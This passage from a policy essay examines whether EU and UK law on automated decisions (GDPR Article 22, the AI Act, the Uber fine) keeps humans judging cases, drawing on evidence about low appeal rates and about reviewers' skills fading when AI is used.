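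The exceptions have limits. A company must show that an automated decision is necessary for the contract, and consent must be explicit. The Court also held that national laws cannot authorise automated decisions that violate the GDPR's general principles, which include fairness, accuracy and collecting no more data than necessary. These rules might make it hard for a parliament to justify automating a particular kind of decision. But they concern how an organisation treats the people whose data it uses, and they do not become harder to satisfy as more agencies automate their decisions.

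According to the Court, the purpose of the ban in Article 22 is to protect individuals against the particular risks that automated processing poses to their rights and freedoms. So if safeguards reduce those risks enough for each individual, Article 22 provides no further reason to keep a human involved.

Where no exception applies, the ban can still preserve a good deal of human judgment. An official may read the AI's recommendation first, but she must have the knowledge, authority and opportunity to reach a different conclusion. It is harder for a regulator to check whether she uses them, especially if the AI is usually right.

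### The Uber case

The largest penalty connected with Article 22 so far shows what the ban can do and how long enforcement can take. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint concerned the information Uber gave drivers, its transfers of their data outside the EU, and automated decisions to disconnect them from the platform. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

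On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber. It had already fined the company €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for data transfers. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the findings behind the 2026 fine, which cover incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and permanently if the ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were inactive. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

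Uber disputes much of this. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that the software looked for drivers who seemed to take unnecessary detours or accept trips they did not intend to complete. Uber replied that these suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber also called the policies "historic" and said it had abandoned them years ago, according to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026). It said it now offers human reviews and lets drivers appeal.

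The disagreement about permanent deactivations is factual, and an earlier case gives some reason to doubt Uber's account. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of four drivers whose accounts Uber had terminated for alleged fraud. Uber said that staff in Kraków had reviewed the terminations. According to Mike, Uber could not show what those reviewers had done, so the court applied Article 22 and ordered the company to disclose how it had reached the decisions.

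The temporary suspensions instead raise the legal question of whether they significantly affect drivers. The Dutch authority decided that they do, because a driver with a blocked account cannot earn, but the Amsterdam District Court had concluded the opposite in 2021. Uber has appealed, and by October 2026 no court had given a final ruling. The size of the fine is also uncertain. PPC Land (2026) calculates it at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, below the 4% maximum. It also reports that nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR has been annulled or is under challenge.

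The case supports the prohibition reading. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that a human should have looked at the decisions first, a requirement that did not depend on drivers asking for review. Uber has stopped the practices, so drivers who never complained may benefit too. But the investigation began with complaints from 171 people, who had an organisation to help them, and the fine came about six years later. Even a ban that applies automatically is enforced only if somebody notices a breach and an authority has time to pursue it. PPC Land reports that Dutch regulators imposed fines in only 0.03% of cases between 2018 and 2023.

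The case also shows that the ban tends to keep rare decisions for humans, such as permanent deactivations for low ratings, of which Uber counted 126 in a year. Uber's software continuously matched drivers with passengers and set prices, making more choices than humans could realistically judge one by one. The foundation WIE International claims in a Dutch collective action that Uber also violates Article 22 by automatically setting drivers' pay and allocating rides. If the action succeeds, the article will cover much more of the everyday running of a platform, though Uber could still try to rely on an exception.

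### Human oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act's main duties apply to AI systems that it classes as high-risk, whether or not a system has been used to make a decision about a particular person. These include many of the systems used to score borrowers, select and manage workers, and decide who gets public benefits. Article 14 requires the companies that build these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what a system can and cannot do, notice when it is malfunctioning, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, as something the overseers must be able to remain aware of.

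Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also follow the builder's instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and suspend use if they think the system presents a serious risk. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Some deployers, mainly public bodies, must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use.

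This kind of oversight need not involve judging individual cases. Each of the 100 agencies could appoint five trained overseers who watch the AI's error rates, investigate odd patterns and can switch it off. All the agencies could then comply with Articles 14 and 26 while the AI decided 98% of cases alone. The overseers' judgment about the system would be valuable, but the Act generally doesn't require them to weigh the reasons in each claimant's case.

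One exception concerns systems that identify people remotely, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. Article 14 generally forbids a deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This comes closer to requiring human judgment than the rest of the article does, because it applies to every match without anyone having to request it. But it covers a narrow use, and the law can waive it for policing and border control where two checks would be disproportionate.

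Under Article 86, a person who believes that a significant decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights has a right to have the deployer explain what part a high-risk AI system played in the decision and what the decision's main elements were. This right covers some decisions that Article 22 does not, because it also applies when a human made the decision with the AI's help. But it does not let her demand that another human reconsider her case, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

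Complying with the AI Act can also weaken a person's rights under the GDPR. Sarra, whose argument Mike discusses, points out that meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. An organisation that adds human oversight to comply with the AI Act might therefore claim that its decisions are no longer solely automated. The person affected would lose the GDPR's rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, and would be left with an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act. Sarra proposes counting only human involvement that was specific to the case and made a material difference to how it was decided. The five overseers in each agency would not meet this test because they monitor the system as a whole, so their oversight would not take decisions outside Article 22. The test may be hard to apply when an official examined the file carefully and agreed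 with the AI, because her work did not change the outcome.

Most of these duties do not yet apply. They were due to cover systems such as credit scoring from August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Article 86 is also unlikely to have much effect until the duties apply, because it applies only to high-risk systems.

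### Who counts the judgment that is left?

The GDPR and the AI Act approach the same software from different directions.

| | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Articles 14, 26 and 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the claim | The person the decision is about, although the ban applies without a claim | Nobody in particular for the oversight duties; affected people can ask for an explanation |
| What triggers it | A solely automated decision with serious effects on a person | Supplying or using a high-risk system; for an explanation, a significant decision based on its output |
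| What authorities measure | Whether a human took a meaningful part or, failing that, whether an exception and its safeguards apply | Whether competent people can understand, override and stop the system |
| Who enforces it | Data protection authorities and courts | Mainly national market surveillance authorities, which check that products meet EU rules |

The AI Act avoids one weakness of individual rights, since a regulator can find that a system lacks proper oversight without waiting for a complaint. But it regulates one system at a time, just as the GDPR regulates one decision at a time. If the invented country had both laws, a data protection authority could check each agency's legal basis and review desk, while a market surveillance authority checked its overseers. Both might approve all 100 agencies. Neither would have to report that humans now judged one case in fifty instead of every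 case, and neither could refuse the next agency for that reason.

The AI Act creates a public EU database of high-risk systems. A researcher could use it to estimate how many such systems exist in a given field, but not how many cases humans still judge, because the entries describe the systems and not how the organisations using them divide the work between humans and AI. A benefits office that automates 5% of its decisions could have a similar entry to one that automates all of them.

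These laws were never meant to measure how many cases humans still judge, but the EU could require agencies to report it without creating new individual rights. Agencies already know how many cases they process and could record how many a human judged. It would be harder to decide what an authority should do with the total.

### Adding up small automated steps

Mike argues that a long series of minor decisions by software can jointly trigger Article 22 if their total effect on a person's income, credit, services or benefits is serious enough. Courts usually look for one important decision, but software may affect a person gradually. A ranking might give a courier slightly worse shifts each week, and a borrower's credit limit might fall a little every month. Under Mike's proposal, an organisation could not avoid the article by dividing a serious decision into small pieces.

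The best evidence for this comes from Italy, where the data protection authority investigated the food delivery company Deliveroo. Its automated ranking determined which riders could get the busiest slots. No single shift was decisive, but the pattern shaped what riders could earn. The authority found that the system fell under Article 22. Mike also cites an Austrian system that sorted jobseekers into three groups by their predicted chance of finding work. Counsellors gave less support to people in the lowest group, and the classification could influence how public bodies treated them later. The Austrian regulator found the system unlawful, but a court overturned that finding.

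Mike decides which effects count by distinguishing between failing to select someone once and changing that person's standing within a system. A driver who misses one ride can get the next, but a driver whom the software has downgraded may get worse offers for months. This distinction helps explain why courts treated Ola's fines differently from Uber's ride allocation. It fits less well with the rest of the proposal, where Mike suggests that a court might apply Article 22 if drivers had evidence that missed rides had harmed them over time. If the software's allocation causes a driver to miss hundreds of rides, her income could fall substantially, but no single miss changes her standing, so the distinction seems to put missed rides outside the article. A court may have to address this problem in the claim by WIE International.

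The proposal is a scholar's reading of national cases, and the EU's highest court has not adopted it. SCHUFA supports part of it, because the Court refused to treat the credit score as a mere preparatory step. But a score that practically settles one loan application is different from hundreds of small adjustments, none of which is decisive on its own.

Even if courts accepted Mike's whole proposal, it would not capture cumulative delegation, because it adds together many effects on one person. In the invented country, a million people might each receive one accurate decision a year, so no one would experience a series of harmful steps that could be added together. The loss appears only when someone adds up decisions across people and agencies. Article 22's wording is an obstacle to this, since it refers to effects on "him or her". Mike also recommends that organisations assess in advance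 how their systems affect people over time, but each assessment would cover only the people whose data that organisation processes.

Judgment can shift to software even when little harm accumulates for any one person. If a court ordered Deliveroo to rank its riders fairly and have a manager reconsider any ranking that a rider disputed, each rider's total harm might be small while software still made nearly all the choices about who worked when.

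### Plans to rewrite Article 22

The ban may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of legislation called the Digital Omnibus. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as an attempt to cut businesses' compliance costs by amending the GDPR, the AI Act and other digital laws. The postponement of the AI Act's duties has passed, but the changes to the GDPR have not.

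According to PPC Land, the Commission's proposal would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. That change might matter little, because the Court of Justice already treated the article as a ban with exceptions in SCHUFA. A change to the contract exception could matter more. At present, someone challenging an automated decision can argue that it was not necessary for the contract because a human could have made it. The proposal would remove that argument by stating that a company may decide by automated means alone even if a human could have made the decision. The company would still have to offer human intervention afterwards.

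The present test already has a weakness, because whether an automated decision is necessary depends partly on whether people could realistically make the decision instead. That could become harder to show as more decisions are delegated and trained staff grow scarce. The proposed wording would let companies automate even while human decisions remain a realistic alternative.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states' governments had agreed on a common negotiating position on the data and privacy rules. The Council, the European Parliament and the Commission will next negotiate a final text in a trilogue, as White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Critics such as Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), object that the Council's position would often make it easier to use data at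 the expense of privacy. As of December 2026, the existing Article 22 and the Court's interpretation of it remain in force.

Britain kept Article 22 of the GDPR when it left the EU but has since moved in the opposite direction from SCHUFA. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the article in UK law with four new ones, which generally permit solely automated decisions with serious effects as long as the organisation tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data. The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in it, which should make it harder to pass off a signature as a review.

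Under the British rules, most of the 100 agencies could automate without a special law authorising it, provided they kept their review desks open. An agency that decided disability benefits would face a stricter rule because it would need to use health data, which is sensitive. That rule would be the same whether the agency was the first to automate or the last.

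## How few people contest automated decisions, and why

The British rules, like the exceptions to Article 22, leave it to people to ask for human review. Such a safeguard depends on its take-up, the share of entitled people who use it. The 100-agency example assumed that 2% of claimants would ask for a review. The closest evidence on how many people actually ask comes from a Dutch survey and from American health insurers and online platforms, which must count the appeals they receive.

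### Six steps to a real review

A person must complete six steps before a human reconsiders an automated decision. She must learn that a decision was made about her, learn that software made it, know that she can ask for a human, decide that asking is worth the effort, file the request, and get a reviewer who actually judges the case. Suppose 10,000 people receive an unfavourable automated decision. The pass rates below are invented, and each applies only to the people who completed the previous step.

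| Step | Share who pass | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Learn that there was a decision | 90% | 9,000 |
| Learn that software made it | 50% | 4,500 |
| Know about the right | 60% | 2,700 |
| Think a request worth the effort | 50% | 1,350 |
| File the request | 80% | 1,080 |
| Get a real review | 75% | 810 |

At least half of the people who reach each step get past it, but only 8.1% get a real review. People who got what they wanted rarely ask for one, so if one decision in five is unfavourable, the 1,080 requests come from 50,000 decisions, a rate of about 2%.

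Fixing one step helps less than one might hope. If a publicity campaign taught everybody about the right, the number of real reviews would rise from 810 to 1,350. For half of the 10,000 to get one, about 89% of those who reach each step would have to pass it.

People do not always go through the steps in the table one by one. A woman whose bank refuses her a loan may complain and get a human review without suspecting that software was involved, and a union or a lawyer can help someone past several steps at once. But each step does stop some people. PPC Land describes the case of Jason, a Dutch man who had waited a long time for social housing and was never invited to a viewing. He had no refusal to contest, and learned only when he eventually asked to see his data that software had miscalculated his income and screened him out.

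People also often don't suspect that software was involved in a decision. In a Dutch survey, 87% of respondents thought that an algorithm was probably behind advertisements that followed someone around the web, but only 36% thought so about a case like Jason's and 39% about repeated rejections by large employers. The problem is growing in recruitment. The Dutch data protection authority's *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) finds that employers are using AI much more to select staff. The government could tell people when software is involved. A motion in *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid* (2025), a record from the lower house of the Dutch parliament, asked it to inform citizens whenever partly automated risk selection had led to a decision about them, and to explain in its letters how to object.

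Even people who request human review may get only a reviewer's signature on the automated decision. The Dutch privacy authority inspected the country's tax office on twelve points of privacy law and found that it fell short on ten, according to Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026). Among other things, the tax office could not show that humans were meaningfully involved in decisions that used algorithms. A taxpayer would have no way of knowing whether staff had read a decision before approving it, though the finding does not prove that they approved everything unread.

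### What Dutch residents know and do

The research firm Invior carried out the survey for the same authority in April 2025, and the authority published the results a year later. Invior invited 10,000 members of its online citizens' panel, and 1,480 completed the questionnaire. PPC Land reports that 37% of respondents did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions. By comparison, only 11% did not know they could ask what an organisation does with their data, and 19% did not know they could have it corrected or deleted.

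The 63% figure for awareness of the right to human intervention may be too high. Invior's list of rights included a false one, "not to be treated by a computer", and 37% of respondents thought they had it, so some were probably ticking whatever sounded reasonable. People who take part in survey panels may also be better informed than the general public. Digital skill didn't seem to help much, since 40% of the most skilled group believed they had no right to human oversight. The 21 focus group participants thought the right was important but had not known they could invoke it.

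Invior also asked respondents whether an organisation had ever made an adverse decision about them that it couldn't explain. About 280 people (19%) said yes, mentioning job rejections, blocked accounts, fines and refused loans. Of this group, 44% complained to the organisation, 5% went to the data protection authority, and 39% made no complaint.

PPC Land calls these decisions automated, but respondents were not asked whether software had made them, and some may have been made by staff who explained them badly. The figures describe how people respond to an unexplained setback. They do not measure how many people use the right to human review, and a person can complain about a decision without asking for anyone to reconsider it.

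Of those who made no complaint, 31% said they did not know that they could, and 27% said they did not know where or how. Another 20% thought the matter was not serious enough, and 18% saw no point. This group had only about 110 people, so each figure could easily be off by seven to nine percentage points. Still, it seems that more of them stayed silent because they did not know they could complain, or how to, than because they were indifferent.

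Awareness of data rights can grow. DutchNews' *Privacy complaints to Dutch watchdog jump 75% in a year* reports that the Dutch authority received more than 13,500 complaints and tips in 2025. The authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, took the increase as a sign that people were becoming more aware of their rights. The law firm Linklaters reports that formal written complaints nearly doubled, to 5,077. But most complaints were about organisations that would not disclose or delete people's data, and the survey found that most people already knew they had rights to access and deletion. The increase is consistent with people using the rights they have heard of, but it is not evidence that more of them are asking for a human reviewer.

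### Appeals against insurers and platforms

American health insurers have to report how often people appeal, and the rates differ greatly with the kind of decision. KFF, a health research organisation, has analysed two sets of these reports. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers insurers' decisions about whether to pay for care a patient has already had, in private plans that people buy through a government website. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers requests for approval before treatment, mostly in private plans that replace the government's Medicare coverage. The table also includes the European Union's Digital Services Act, which lets people contest a platform's decision to remove a post or suspend an account. The figures for the Act come from the European Commission's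 *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

| System | Unfavourable decisions | Share appealed | Appeals that changed the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace health plans, 2024 | 85 million denied claims | about 0.3% | about 34% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 4.1 million denied requests | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 72,029 denied requests | 6.4% | 28.7% |
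| Online platforms in the EU, first two years | total not given | unknown | 30% of 165 million appeals |

The stakes may explain part of the gap between 0.3% and 11.5%. A patient whose insurer refuses to approve a hospital stay in advance could go without it, and the doctor who ordered the stay has a reason to help with the appeal. Take-up also varies by year and by insurer. In Medicare Advantage it was 7.5% in 2019, and in 2024 it ranged from 1.6% at one insurer to 19.9% at another.

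The fact that 99.7% of marketplace denials went unappealed does not mean that millions of people gave up on a good case. Word & Brown's *ACA Plans Denied 19% Of In-Network Claims In 2024* reports that AHIP, the insurers' trade group, attributes most denials to incomplete or duplicate claims, uncovered services and unproven treatments, and says that "an appeal is always available". The data partly support this. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave for denials were administrative, and only 5% concerned whether the care was medically necessary. But another 36% were listed only as "other", so AHIP's explanation is hard to check. A doctor's office may also send in a new claim instead of appealing, and KFF notes that the old one still counts as a denial even if the insurer pays the new one.

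High reversal rates also need careful interpretation. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 80.7% of the denials that were appealed. The first decision may have been wrong in these cases, but KFF points out that the original request may just have lacked documents. People with strong cases are also more likely to appeal, so one cannot assume the same rate for denials that nobody appealed. Even a much lower rate would mean a large loss, though, because there were about 3.6 million of those denials. If appeals would have overturned only one in ten, about 360,000 patients' requests failed because nobody appealed, almost as many as the 380,000 that succeeded on appeal.

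The platforms received far more appeals, perhaps because a user often notices at once that a post has gone and can complain for free. But without the total number of moderation decisions, we can't tell whether the 165 million represents high or very low take-up. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and finds that the platforms reversed 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome. The rate was 9.6% at YouTube and 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. This spread probably reflects differences in what each company counts as a complaint as much as differences in the quality of its decisions.

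Very few people go on to an independent reviewer. Maynard counted 14,989 disputes before outside bodies in that half-year, about one for every 3,000 complaints the platforms had decided. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, received more than 24,000 complaints in the year to March 2026, according to Courthouse News. The Sun Malaysia reports that the centre has called dispute bodies Europe's best-kept secret. In the United States, patients likewise took only 4% of the denials upheld by marketplace insurers to an outside reviewer, and in a 2023 KFF survey only 40% of insured adults believed they had a right to do so.

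None of these statistics separates decisions by AI from decisions by people. Insurers process claims with automated systems that the public knows little about, and their appeal figures don't indicate which denials came from software or whether a human handled the appeal. The statistics therefore show how people respond when the law entitles them to a review, but not whether they contest automated decisions more or less readily than human ones. People could well use a right to human review less often, since they usually also have to find out that a machine made the decision.

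### Three obstacles

Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, names three reasons why people who could challenge a use of AI often don't. One, the "knowledge gap problem", is that AI systems and the ways organisations use them are opaque, so people may not notice that a system has harmed them, or may be unable to prove it. Better explanations would help, but organisations can't always provide them. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, the Dutch authority accepts in its draft guidance of April 2026 that nobody can currently explain the results of opaque models adequately, and concludes that organisations using such models are unlikely to meet their duty to explain.

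The "threshold problem" arises when a harm seems too small to be worth challenging. CK was exceptional in pursuing Dun & Bradstreet to the EU's highest court over a phone contract of €10 a month. Most people would have tried another phone company. Complaining can also carry risks. By Maynard's count, platforms imposed 1.65 million suspensions for plainly unfounded complaints in half a year, over 90% of them at YouTube. Such suspensions may be necessary against spam, but the risk of one could deter a user who is unsure of her case.

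Smuha's "egocentrism problem" is that a person may accept a practice because she benefits from it. She then seems to have waived her right to object, which also makes it harder for anyone else to object on her behalf. Smuha's example is profiling for political manipulation, where one person's consent to the use of her data does not protect other people's interest in a fair election. "Egocentrism" is a harsh word for some of this behaviour. A borrower who prefers an automated answer in one minute to a human answer in a week is hardly selfish, and she has no particular duty to consider the future of loan officers.

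A publicity campaign can narrow the knowledge gap, and a free online form can lower the threshold, but neither gives people who are happy with their decisions a reason to object. Smuha was also writing about systems that do harm, while most claimants in the invented country have no hidden harm to discover.

### Does silence mean satisfaction?

Few people may contest decisions mainly because they are content with them. Some evidence fits this explanation. A fifth of the Dutch respondents who did not contest a decision did not think their case was serious, and marketplace insurers upheld two thirds of the denials that patients appealed. If most decisions are correct, a great deal of time would be wasted if everybody appealed.

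But a lack of complaints can also hide serious harm. According to Computable, Wolfsen has said that problems with fraud-detection algorithms at the Dutch tax office and the student finance agency came to light late. He thinks more openness from those agencies and more alertness from judges would have prevented much suffering. People who did not know about the algorithms could hardly have been satisfied with them, and the silence of the Dutch respondents who didn't know that they could complain, or how, is also poor evidence of satisfaction.

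An experiment could separate the two explanations better than any of these figures. An agency could tell a random half of the people it turns down, in plain words, that software made the decision and how to reach a human. If few of them asked for a review and hardly any of those won, satisfaction would be the likelier explanation. If requests and successful challenges both rose sharply, people would previously have failed to contest decisions because they lacked this information.

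Anyone who relies on the right to human review to limit delegation has a problem whether people don't contest automated decisions because they lack information or because they are satisfied. If they lack information, the right fails many of the people it was meant to protect. Satisfied people may be well protected by the right, but they will not use it to keep humans making the decisions.

### Can a few complaints change a whole system?

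The small number of people who contest decisions may matter less if a few complaints can force an organisation to change how it treats everyone. The complaint by 171 Uber drivers led to a fine over practices that affected many others. Smuha cites the 2019 Urgenda case as an example of individual rights helping with a problem that affects all of society. In that case, the Dutch courts used human rights to make the state cut greenhouse gas emissions. Organisations can also respond before anybody sues. A bank that expects one expensive lawsuit a year has a reason to check its software in advance.

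This is the best defence of a right that few people use, and it would be wrong to judge such a right by the number of requests alone. But the defence holds only if somebody turns a complaint into a general remedy. The Dutch authority stepped in on about a third of the complaints it received in 2025, usually by explaining the rules or helping to settle the matter, and opened 29 deeper investigations into Dutch organisations, according to DutchNews. Smuha also warns that cases like Urgenda usually still require someone to show individual harm, so they will not work everywhere.

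Organisations also learn from complaints. A bank that loses a case over a wrong refusal will want to avoid wrong refusals. It could hire more loan officers, but it could also buy more accurate software, write clearer letters and run a better review desk. Those last three changes help borrowers, but they also give the next borrower less reason to ask for a human, so successful complaints can make delegation run more smoothly without slowing it down. A complaint would slow delegation if a court ruled that the bank may not automate the decision at all, but that would be the effect of a ban rather than of reviewing a case.

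### If everyone objected

If everybody passed every step and every reviewer did the job properly, humans in the invented country would again weigh all 1,000,000 cases a year, and the right would preserve human judgment in decisions about individuals.

A right to human review would still not cover decisions that aren't about a particular person. A housing provider that let software sort its waiting list could owe an applicant a human review of their place on it, but no applicant could demand a review of how many homes the software recommended building, or where. Some of the people most affected by that choice would not have joined the list yet.

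## Why human review needs a supply of competent human judges

The agencies could go back to judging all 1,000,000 cases only if they found enough people able to do it. Parliament can create a right to human review with a single vote, but officers take years to learn to judge cases well and may lose the ability if they stop doing it. The right therefore depends on a reviewer pool, meaning the people who can judge a kind of case competently without relying on the machine under review.

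### What a reviewer needs

Regulators have begun to specify what human reviewers must do beyond signing off on a decision. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation text from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, lists questions for organisations, such as whether reviewers can consider facts that the algorithm ignores and how they can overrule its result. In one example, software marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and a human reviewer sees that the worker had been at the dentist. Britain's regulator has proposed similar conditions in draft guidance. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, reviewers would have to look at a decision before it takes effect, have the power to change it, consider the relevant data, and understand the system's logic and limits.

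A real review requires authority to overrule the machine, access to information the machine didn't use, enough time, and skill that doesn't come from the machine. An agency can grant authority and provide time and information, but it can't produce skill at short notice. The Dutch text describes a recruiter who interviews an applicant and concludes that they lack leadership qualities, although an algorithm has given them a 9 based on their cover letter. The recruiter can't put a number on this impression and may start to doubt it. To disagree with confidence, a recruiter needs good reason to trust their own judgment, which usually comes from judging many applicants and seeing how they turned out.

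The AI Act requires overseers to be competent, and PPC Land reports that an Austrian court has told organisations to train reviewers not to adopt an algorithm's results uncritically. These rules give each organisation a reason to look for skilled reviewers, but they don't ensure that there are enough of them for every organisation.

### Skill as a shared stock

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) warns that the humans meant to check a medical AI may gradually become less able to do so. It argues that hospitals must maintain their pathologists' expertise even if AI can handle the volume of work, because nobody can oversee the AI without that expertise.

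The invented country shows how quickly the pool could shrink. Suppose an officer must judge 200 cases a year (also an invented figure) to stay competent. The last column of the table shows each judge's workload if the share of people at automated agencies who ask for a review then rises from 2% to 10%.

| Agencies using the AI | Cases humans judge each year | Judges this keeps in practice | Cases per judge if requests rise to 10% |
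|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 200 |
| 50 | 510,000 | 2,550 | 216 |
| 90 | 118,000 | 590 | 322 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 100 | 1,000 |

Once every agency has automated, 100,000 requests would go to 100 judges. If a proper review takes four hours, a judge who works 1,760 hours a year can complete 440. Together the judges could review 44,000 cases, and the other 56,000 people would have to wait or accept a sign-off without a proper review. Judges might also rush, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) warns that time pressure can affect the outcome of a review.

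The shortage appears late. When half the agencies are automated, the same rise in requests adds only 16 cases per judge per year, so a government that tested its review system then would find little wrong.

Each agency that automates takes 9,800 cases a year away from human judges, enough to keep 49 of them in practice. Those judges might have moved to another agency or trained its beginners. So when one agency delegates its decisions to AI, it slightly weakens the right to human review for people who have never dealt with that agency.

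This argument depends on skills transferring between agencies, and someone who judges housing claims well may judge visa applications badly. If skills didn't transfer at all, one agency's choice to automate would not affect claimants elsewhere, but each automated agency would have only a single judge in practice, and none if she resigned. Skills such as weighing conflicting evidence probably do transfer, while knowledge of particular rules probably doesn't transfer much.

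The pool of competent judges is also hard to rebuild. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on how many colonoscopies a trainee needs before finding enough of the growths that can lead to cancer: 325 in male patients and 539 in female patients. If a beginner in the invented country needed 400 supervised cases, training 100 new judges would take 40,000 cases, as many as the review desks receive in two years. A surge in requests would provide plenty of cases to learn from, but the 100 people able to supervise would have no time to teach.

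### Does skill fade around AI?

Colonoscopy also provides the best-known evidence that experts can lose skill when they work with AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced software for spotting polyps in late 2021. The clinics switched the software on or off according to the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After it arrived, that share fell to 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. The true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

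The study was observational, so AI may not have caused the whole drop. The clinics' workload rose from 795 colonoscopies to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the extra work might have caused the drop. The patients also differed somewhat between the two periods, though the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

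Puzzlingly, when the doctors in the study used the AI in the later period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, less often than they had without it a few months earlier. Either they had lost so much skill that the AI could not make up for it, or something else at the clinics had changed. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed about the same.

Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting loss of skill in Norway, where they followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that could easily be chance. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this change was not significant either after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. However,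 three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and ordinary learning over nearly two years could have hidden a loss.

The two results may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after the AI is gone. That would be good news for a government that wanted to take decisions back from AI, but less reassuring for human review, because reviewers would work alongside the AI all the time.

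Neither study shows what happens to people who stop practising. The doctors in both countries kept examining patients, while most officers in the invented country would no longer judge any cases. Research on experts is also scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of studies on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. A pool of reviewers would plausibly lose its skill through disuse, but no one has measured how fast.

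### Learning to judge with AI help

A reviewer pool also needs newcomers, and experiments on learning give some reason to worry that AI use could weaken their skills. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the largest, participants worked on fraction problems for about 15 minutes, some with an AI assistant, and then everyone did three more problems without help. Those who had used the AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the others. The loss was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers, who solved 65%, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. People chose how to use the AI, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the randomised one, although the groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand.

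In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested a skill closer to a reviewer's. They asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library and let a random half use AI. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can see that code is wrong and explain why. Reviewing an AI's work takes much the same ability.

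An agency might not notice that its trainees were learning less. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and their AI-assisted results led to overestimates of how well they would do alone. A manager who saw only AI-assisted files could overrate the trainees in the same way.

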